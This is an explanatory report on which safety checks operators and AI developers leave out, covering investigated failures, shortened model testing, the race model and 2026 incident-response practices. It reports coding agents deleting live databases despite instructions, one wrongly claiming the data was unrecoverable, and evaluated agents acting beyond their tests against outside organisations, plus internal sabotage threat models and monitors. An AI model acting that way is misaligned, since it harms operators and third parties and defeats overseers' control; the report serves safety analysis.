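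Aqrawi-Whitcomb proposes a short list of minimum safeguards for the purchase contract. The vendor must disclose the system's data sources and known limitations and keep a log of its decisions. The contract must name who can pause or reverse those decisions and set out what happens when data or connections fail. The buyer should insist on these terms before signing, because it loses most of its bargaining power once it depends on the system. These safeguards would make a bad system easier to stop, but they would do much less to show beforehand that the system was safe.

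Utilities can also share some of the cost. If $100,000 of the work is on the agent itself rather than the town's system, 25 similar utilities could pay $4,000 each, and the town's total would fall to $54,000. Each would still pay for its own hazard analysis, local tests and drills. An advisory trial can bring some of the benefit early, since staff can follow good recommendations from the first day.

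The claim that the existing system is worse also needs evidence. The company knows how often its present controls have failed, but it can only guess the agent's failure rate until it tests the agent. If the present controls are dangerous, a timer or a new alarm may fix the worst problems sooner and for less money. The objection is strongest where a utility has too few staff to run the old system safely and no simpler repair would help. A quick trial within tight limits may then be safer than waiting, but a utility that short of staff would also struggle to take over by hand if the agent failed.

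## Which checks did operators leave out in cases that were investigated?

In the nine cases below, the organisation commonly either had nothing outside the system that could stop it when it went wrong, or changed something without analysing the risks again. The supplier, rather than the operator, often left out the check. Investigators documented commercial pressure in some cases, but seldom showed that it caused a particular omission.

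Five of the cases involve AI: Uber's test car, a hospital prediction model and three coding agents. The other four are historical cases of ordinary software that followed fixed rules. They are still useful because people have to decide how to test and release a system whether or not it learned its behaviour from data.

### Changes that nobody fully analysed again

The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS, which was not AI, that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and let it turn the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped a second condition for activating it. After these changes, a single faulty sensor could activate MCAS, and could do so again each time the pilots corrected the nose position.

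Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as "major", a grade that did not require engineers to trace every fault that might cause one. Boeing kept that grade after the change and did not send certification documents detailing the new version to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the tail but did not reproduce a faulty sensor, which would have set off several other cockpit warnings. According to Business Jet Traveler, congressional investigators criticised Boeing's assumptions about how fast pilots would respond.

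The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that a Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people and an Ethiopian Airlines crash less than five months later killed 157. Between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the fault. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

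*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) blames Boeing's engineers, its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it is partly a political document, but Indonesia's accident investigators also criticised the assumptions about pilots.

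Industrial control protocols became dangerous for a similar reason, except that the change was in their surroundings. Modbus, which the American company Modicon introduced in 1979, lets a computer read and change the settings of a controller. Each message names a device, an action and a value, but contains no password or other proof of who sent it. This mattered little while plant networks were closed to outsiders. From the 1990s, many plant owners connected these networks to office computers, and some to the internet, without replacing the controllers.

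In January 2024 attackers sent Modbus commands to heating controllers in Lviv, Ukraine. The security company Dragos reported that more than 600 apartment buildings lost their heating for almost two days in freezing weather. No single person decided to leave out the check. Thousands of owners, over several decades, connected old equipment without asking whether isolation had been its only protection. (Passwords would have helped only partly, since an attacker can steal one.)

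### Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber car in self-driving mode hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross a road away from a crossing, although its staff regularly encountered such pedestrians and trained for them.

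Uber's software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm and to give the person in the driver's seat time to take over. After that second the car could no longer stop in time, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

Uber had removed two safeguards outside the software that might have helped. One was the Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. When a British research centre repeated the crash on a test track, using the same model of car and a dummy with a bicycle, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

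Uber had also removed the second employee from its test cars. Until the autumn of 2017, one employee watched the road while another recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, and told investigators that this let it run more test cars. On the night of the crash, the driver streamed a video on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and still avoid the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

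Uber had reason to expect its test drivers to be inattentive. In the eleven months to February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its rule against using phones and dismissed nine of them. Every test car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or dedicated safety manager.

The missing safeguards turned out to be practical. Uber changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's braking system could stay on, put a second person back in the car, cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour, and resumed testing nine months after the crash. A second person might not have saved the woman's life, because that person might have been looking at the laptop, but few people would watch a video while driving with a colleague beside them.

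### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic had developed and validated the model itself, using 405,000 patient encounters. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that in 2021 University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation.

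The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Their main measure was the probability that Epic's model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. This probability is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

Out of every 1,000 hospital stays in the study, about 66 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 181 stays and was right in 22 of them, so it missed 44 cases and gave 159 false alarms. The researchers measured accuracy rather than deaths, and nobody knows how many patients the model harmed, if any.

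Much of the gap between the two results comes from what each side counted as sepsis. Epic took its cases from hospital bills and dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened. The researchers used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after a doctor had acted. Epic disputed their study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepts in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but he thinks its definition isn't the one that matters to patients. Without running its own test, a hospital that relied on Epic's figure could not have known how much the definition affected the result.

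Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and hospitals again adopted it widely before there was independent evidence from several hospital systems. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) then tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The second version performed much better than the first, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92 on the same measure. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

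The new version also illustrates why each hospital needs its own test, even though all four hospital systems had first tuned it on their own past patients. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the Michigan hospital had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. Depending on the site, 74 to 87 per cent of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The results also leave out the 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet.

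Even independent tests can overstate how well a model like this performs. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) scored the second version in two ways on 31,951 hospital stays. The model reached 0.86 when they judged each patient by the highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. The lower figure may be more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to act on a particular alert.

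### One missed server and one faulty update

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. In the summer of 2012 it prepared its order software, which was not AI, for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the SEC, the US securities regulator.

Knight copied the new code to its servers in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight, and Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to check the work. The missed server still had trading code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that signalled to this code when an order was complete, and did not retest the code afterwards. The new software reused an old setting that switched the disused code on.

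When the programme opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault before the market opened, but staff did not normally read such messages. The account that filled up with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight also had no procedure for halting the software. While it was still trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which made the old code run on those as well.

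Knight staged its rollout over five days, but it still failed. No customer orders could use the new programme until the programme opened, so the staging probably showed only that the servers kept running.

CrowdStrike, a security software company, did not stage the update it sent to its customers' Windows computers on 19 July 2024. The update contained new threat-detection rules, and about 8.5 million computers crashed, according to CyberScoop. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* describes disruption to surgeries and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

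According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the fault arose because the rules could refer to 21 pieces of information about what a computer was doing, but the program supplied only 20. In every test and every earlier update, the rule for the twenty-first item accepted any value, so the program never had to look it up. One of the new rules required a specific value, so the program read past the end of its list. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike says these rules are separate from its AI detection models.

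In its first review, CrowdStrike said it had released the update on the basis of tests run in March, its trust in an automated checker that turned out to have a bug, and the success of earlier releases. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) quotes Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, as saying that the company issued 10 to 12 such updates a day and sent each one to all customers in one session. If it had sent this one to 1 per cent of the computers first and waited, about 85,000 might have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

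The hospitals and call centres could not have staged the update themselves, because CrowdStrike gave customers that control only after the outage.

### Coding agents with too much access

The best-documented failures of AI agents in companies' live systems involve coding agents that deleted things. The accounts come mainly from the companies and customers involved, so they are weaker evidence than an official investigation would be.

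In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database, although he had told it to make no changes without his permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback function.

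Lemkin's freeze existed only as an instruction in a prompt, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent doing development work had deleted live data, and wrote that this "should never be possible". The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. It also announced an easier way to restore a project and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

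Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about a failure in December 2025. The newspaper reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro deleted and recreated part of a live system, interrupting a customer service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed human error over access permissions and said any other tool could have had the same effect. It also said the interruption affected only a cost-reporting service in one region of China. On either account, an engineer had wider permissions than intended and nobody else had to approve the change. Amazon has since required a colleague's review for access to live systems.

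In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, wrote that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted his company's live database and backups in nine seconds. By his account, the agent was working on a test system when it found an access key in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but the key also allowed deletions at the hosting company, Railway. Railway kept the backups in the same place as the data, so one command deleted both. Railway later recovered the data and added a delay before deletions take effect.

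### Which omissions recur

| Case | AI? | Missing check | Who left it out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial protocols, from 1979 | No | Authentication; a new risk review on connection to wider networks | Equipment makers and plant owners | Attacks such as the one on Lviv's heating in 2024 |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | No | Second review; retest of old code; stop procedure | Knight | Over $460 million lost |
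| Boeing 737 MAX, 2016 to 2019 | No | Full hazard analysis after a design change | Boeing, under weak FAA oversight | 346 deaths |
| Epic sepsis model, from 2018 | Yes | Independent validation before wide use | Epic and the hospitals | Two thirds of cases missed in the 2021 study; harm unknown |
| Uber test car, 2018 | Yes | Separate emergency braking; second person; supervision of drivers | Uber | One death |
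| CrowdStrike, 2024 | No | Staged rollout; a test of the twenty-first item | CrowdStrike | About 8.5 million computers crashed |
| Replit, 2025 | Yes | Separation of live data; approval before deletion | Replit | Database deleted, then recovered |
| Amazon, 2025 | Yes | Limited permissions; second person's approval | Amazon | Service interrupted, reportedly for 13 hours |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Yes | Limited permissions; separate backups; approval before deletion | PocketOS and its suppliers | Database and backups deleted, then recovered |

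Operators most often left out an effective barrier outside the system, which was missing in six of the nine cases. Knight couldn't halt its software, Uber had switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and the three coding agents could delete live systems or data without anyone's approval. Modbus controllers carry out any correctly written command.

In five cases, somebody changed the system or its surroundings without fully checking what the change did to the risks. Besides Boeing and the owners of industrial networks, Knight moved a function without retesting the old code, Uber went from two people to one, and CrowdStrike used a field that its tests had never exercised. Independent or second-person review was missing at Knight, Epic and Amazon. A staged rollout would have made the most obvious difference at CrowdStrike. (These counts depend on how one groups the omissions. The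 missing second person at Uber, for example, could count as a missing review.)

Only the Epic and Uber failures depended much on how a learned model behaves. The agents' failures came mostly from ordinary mistakes in access control. Limits on permissions and a delay before deletion would protect a company just as well from an engineer's mistakes, which is roughly Amazon's point. Unlike an engineer, though, an agent can find a stray access key and use it within seconds.

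Airlines, hospitals and PocketOS all depended on tests or settings that a supplier had chosen. An operator that ran every check it could might still have suffered several of these failures.

### How much pressure is documented

| Case | What the evidence documents | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Production pressure, as one of five main factors in the House report | That it made engineers skip a particular analysis |
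| Uber | The move to one person allowed more test cars | That Uber was trying to save wages or meet a deadline |
| Epic | Federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates | That hospitals skipped tests for this reason |
| Knight | A fixed opening date, 29 days after the regulator approved the programme | That haste made the technician miss a server |
| CrowdStrike | 10 to 12 updates a day, designed for a fast response to new threats | That CrowdStrike considered staging and rejected it as too slow |
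| Amazon | A reported target for engineers' weekly use of AI tools | That the target led to loose permissions |

The evidence of commercial pressure is strongest for Boeing. It was competing with a new Airbus model and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Boeing therefore had a reason to present MCAS as a minor feature, but that alone doesn't establish that money decided how it rated one hazard.

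Uber's statement to investigators is good evidence because it concerns the safeguard Uber removed. But the company also said a new tablet had made the second person's work easier, so it may have believed one person could do both jobs safely.

For Replit, PocketOS and the industrial protocols, I know of no documented deadline or budget that explains the missing checks. Replacing thousands of working controllers would be expensive, and a founder who uses a coding agent presumably wants to work quickly. These motives are plausible, but one could suggest similar ones for almost any failure.

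### The limits of accident evidence

Investigators study failures, so they mostly see a missing check when something has gone wrong. Suppose that companies make 10,000 software releases, 9,000 without a second review and 1,000 with one, and that 1 per cent of each group fails. Investigators who examine the 100 failures will find that 90 had no second review, even though the reviews made no difference. If reviews halved the failure rate, 90 of the 95 failures would have had no second review, so the accident reports would look almost the same.

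The companies in these cases had often skipped the same step before, usually without harm, which made the risk look smaller than it was. CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 updates a day, or about 4,000 a year, each to every customer at once. Uber's cars had driven the route of the fatal crash about 50,000 times.

The missing step also looks obvious in hindsight. The SEC writes that "a simple double-check" could have prevented Knight's loss. That's probably right, though a second technician can miss a server too. The 97 emails look like a clear warning to anyone who knows what happened next, but Knight had not designed them as alerts.

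The documents also have different purposes. Knight paid $12 million to settle with the SEC, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). CrowdStrike investigated itself but also hired two outside firms to review its code. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, which may make witnesses more willing to talk.

Some of the evidence avoids these problems. The British track test compared the outcome with what the Volvo's own brakes would probably have done. Wong and colleagues included consecutive patients, whether or not anything had gone wrong, and ran the old model in the background alongside the new one. Unlike an accident report, their study can therefore show how often each model was right.

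Nothing similar exists for software releases or coding agents. Measuring how much a second review or a staged rollout helps would require counting the deployments that went well, with and without that check. No regulator seems to collect those figures, and companies have little reason to disclose the checks they skipped without consequence.

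## Which checks do AI developers shorten or skip?

AI developers seldom get a truly independent review of their safety tests, and OpenAI has reportedly cut pre-release testing from months to days. Checks before internal use are harder for outsiders to see, but OpenAI has disclosed that many of its staff were using its models before outside testers had finished testing them. Competition probably explains part of this, but ordinary error is at least as likely an explanation for the evaluations that went wrong in 2026.

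These omissions also affect the operators who use the developers' models. The small town's water company could test a pump agent on its own tank, but it can't repeat the developer's tests of the underlying model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that almost all of them run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. If one of those three companies skips a test, it can therefore affect thousands of operators who have never dealt with that company directly.

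### From months of testing to days

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper's sources, eight people familiar with the matter, also described fewer resources and less thorough tests, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that GPT-4, by comparison, had six months of testing before its release in 2023. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made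 its evaluations faster.

OpenAI's reply could be true. Suppose a developer used to run 100 tests by hand, one a day. If software now runs 90 of them overnight and people still do the other ten, testing takes 11 days instead of 100 and covers the same ground. But automated tests check for dangers that someone has already thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. A one-week test would have ended before then.

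Developers have also published safety reports late or not at all. These reports, usually called system cards or model cards, describe a model's tests and known risks. TechCrunch reported in the spring of 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model, then published a card some weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no system card, saying the model didn't need one because it was not at the frontier. A missing report doesn't prove that a developer skipped a test, but without the report, a hospital or utility can't tell whether it did.

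A developer can also test less by deciding that fewer things need testing. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. Or a developer can change a model after testing it. Google DeepMind said in a 2026 survey that it had made "very minor" adjustments to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, and that the model card summary hadn't mentioned them. The changes may well have been harmless, but a buyer who reads the card has no reason to ask about them.

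### Thirty agents and nine companies

Staufer and colleagues narrowed 95 candidates to the 30 agents that were general-purpose, open to the public, and either popular or made by a major company. They used public documents up to the end of 2025 to fill in 45 fields about each agent, eight of them about safety. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about third-party testing.

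The gaps were widest in the products that a business is most likely to buy.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 60% |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 66% |

Makers of workflow agents usually leave safeguards for the customer to set up. Four of the 30 agents, three of them workflow agents, had no documented way for a user to stop them. Only four of the 30 had a system card for the agent itself rather than for the model inside it. This gap is serious because whether an agent behaves dangerously depends on its tools, memory and permissions as well as its model.

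Staufer and colleagues distinguish "none found" from "none", so these figures measure what companies disclose. A company may have tested its agent and kept the results private. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four companies sent substantive comments. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found the same shortage of safety information a year earlier in a different selection of agents.

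The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies rather than products. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine developers under 37 headings up to 3 June 2026. It also sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

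The reviewers found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. Such a trial compares how well people carry out a harmful task with and without the model's help. The reviewers also found that almost none of the companies had an independent review of their safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do use outside testers but offer them payment. Payment alone doesn't discredit a review, since companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work under rules that the client didn't write.

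The grades deserve some caution because the institute can't verify what companies say. It also set no fixed weights, so two experts could reach different grades from the same evidence. Two of the 37 headings record whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use. The list of missing checks is more useful to an operator than the grades.

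### Checks before the staff get a model

The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment, in which many teams use the model for normal work. OpenAI answered that the tests came after. The institute describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose the order, although the survey appendix also records one answer of "before".

Suppose a developer gives a model to 2,000 of its engineers on 1 March, outside testers finish on 1 April, and the public gets the model on 15 April. Outside testing is finished before the public release, but only after the engineers have used the model for a month. Because models now write much of the code at some developers, the engineers may already have used it to write the company's security software or to help train the next model.

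OpenAI acknowledged in its survey answers that a model with strong hacking skills, long-range autonomy and a tendency to sabotage research could plausibly succeed at sabotage from inside the company. Its main safeguard is a second model that monitors everything its internal coding agents do, including their reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious actions. This monitoring can catch problems that no test would have found, but only after the agent has started work. Another company in the survey reported that its formal requirements were less strict for internal use than for public release. Outsiders know about these practices only because the companies chose to answer the survey.

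### Evaluations that reached outside organisations

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had affected organisations not involved in the tests the models were undergoing. The July attack on Hugging Face was the largest case. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

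TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 such accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October. About half reached an outside party. The writer, an executive at the security company Mitiga, puts the true number above 80 by his own count. His company sells protection against intrusions, so the higher figure needs independent support.

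The clearest missing precaution was a check that the test machines were cut off from the internet. Anthropic's models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the machines connected. Each party seems to have assumed something about the other's set-up without confirming it.

Detection and notification were also slow. TechRadar reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. Many organisations delete their security logs after 90 days. Under that policy, Australian officials would have had six days to save the earliest records of the breach, and the three companies would already have lost their records from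 May.

### How a race can make everyone less careful

Competition is the usual explanation for skipped checks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this competition mathematically as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins the race. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

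A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. With an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds danger, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

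s = µ/(en)

and no team then has a reason to change its safety. (If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.) With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

When every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the second team could win with a safety just below 0.2, and it would prefer a nearly 20 per cent chance of success to certain defeat. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.3 to remove that incentive.

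The table applies the formulas to a starting case of two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, then changes one value at a time.

| Case | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capability matters less (µ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Less enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |

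More rivals and more enmity raise the risk here. So does a smaller role for skill, because a team then gains more by cutting corners. More surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know more about where they stand. Today's developers publish benchmark scores and watch one another's releases closely, so they are nearer the last column than the first.

In some cases, adding teams lowers the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take most of the risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. So if capability matters a great deal (µ = 4, with e = 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

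The model's assumptions fit an ordinary product release poorly. It has one race and one winner, whereas a company that launches a chatbot second can still sell it and try again in three months. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds, that nobody regulates them, and that no customer leaves a team with a bad safety record. Most importantly, Armstrong and colleagues assume that skimping on safety helps a team win. If that is so, the model explains how competition could lead to omissions, but it isn't evidence that competition caused any particular omission. Its prediction that a leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger can be tested.

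### Pauses, and a pledge withdrawn

Developers stopped some work for safety reasons in 2026, sometimes to their own disadvantage. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that, after another incident on 20 September, OpenAI paused other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with software tools.

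Those pauses followed incidents, so they are better evidence that companies react to failures than that they look for them beforehand. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of a check that worked. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days later. Dropping a release amid such competition suggests that OpenAI cared about more than winning the race.

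Outside review may improve too. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting third-party evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. This would address the lack of independent review that the Future of Life Institute's experts criticised in July. The value of this access depends on terms such as whether evaluators see models before staff do, and whether they can publish a bad result without the company's consent.

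Several AI developers have weakened their written safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate ones. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such pledges, and one of its reviewers thought Anthropic's change had undermined every company's framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have replaced it.

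A reasonable defence of the change is that if the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the first very powerful system may come from someone less careful. Anthropic also paused some of its work in August without having pledged to. But a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company most, as in a close race, and that is when the new policy lets it continue. The policy's condition about a lead also closely resembles the race model, in which a leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

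### The October practices and the people outside the test

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies write "super intelligence" where most people would write "AI" because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to.

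According to the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits set by its operator. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become one. Several of the practices match the precautions that were missing in the summer. Under these, developers should assess the risks before a training run or evaluation, monitor agents with tools the agents can't alter, and confirm that containment works before restarting after an incident. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should test their controls before relying on them, bring in independent auditors, and start a run only if senior leaders accept the risk.

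The October document is new in its focus on what happens before release. The National Law Review calls it the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents, but CISA (2026) and its foreign partners had already issued guidance on adopting agents on 1 May.

In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive objects that the document is written for the companies that run the tests, not for the organisations that were harmed, which weren't running any. He has a point, because advice about storing model weights is little help to a government office that finds someone else's agent in its system. The definition also excludes actions that an attacker caused by planting instructions for the agent, although the damage to a victim could be the same.

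In one practice, the agencies do tell developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. But all of this is voluntary, so a developer that takes 84 days to notify a victim breaks no rule in the document.

An operator can get firmer terms by contract. At a NIST workshop in May, participants asked for stronger contract provisions on incident notices and vendors' duties, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. But a contract helps only the developer's customers, and Hugging Face could not have negotiated notice terms for a test it didn't know about. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans guidance on incidents that involve autonomous agents.

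### Pressure, error or ignorance?

The remedy for a skipped check depends on why the developer skipped it. A checklist can prevent mistakes, and research or shared incident reports can help developers who don't know a check is needed. A company that skips a check to keep up with its rivals already knows about the check, and will probably keep skipping it until a rule or an agreement binds the rivals too.

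The time a check takes can help show whether a developer skipped it to save time or by mistake. Confirming that a test machine is offline takes very little time compared with a training run that lasts weeks, so a developer would gain almost nothing in a race by skipping it. Error is therefore the likelier explanation for Anthropic's misconfigured tests, although tired people in a hurry also make more errors. A company in a close race has a much clearer motive to shorten six months of expert testing.

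What the company knew also matters. Perhaps nobody foresaw that 1,200 separate agents would organise themselves, and a developer can't test for a danger it hasn't imagined. But ignorance is a poor explanation for the lack of human uplift trials or independent reviews, which outside experts have requested for years. The best evidence of pressure would be a record of a manager refusing a proposed check because of a launch date. The Washington Post's account of GPT-4o comes close, but it relies mainly on unnamed employees, and OpenAI disputes the conclusion. The revised safety frameworks are firmer evidence, because companies state in them that their precautions may depend on what competitors do. However, the frameworks don't show that any company has yet skipped a test for that reason.

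Release dates could provide a more systematic test of whether competition shortens outside testing. Suppose a developer releases 12 models in two years, six of them within two weeks of a rival's launch. If outside testers had a median of 6 days with those six models and 25 days with the others, competition would be a likely cause. If they had about 15 days with both groups, habit or a lack of testers would be more likely. The comparison would also have to allow for the size of each update, since a company may reasonably spend less time testing a minor one. The only records needed are the dates on which staff, outside testers and the public received each model, which developers could publish without revealing how the models work.
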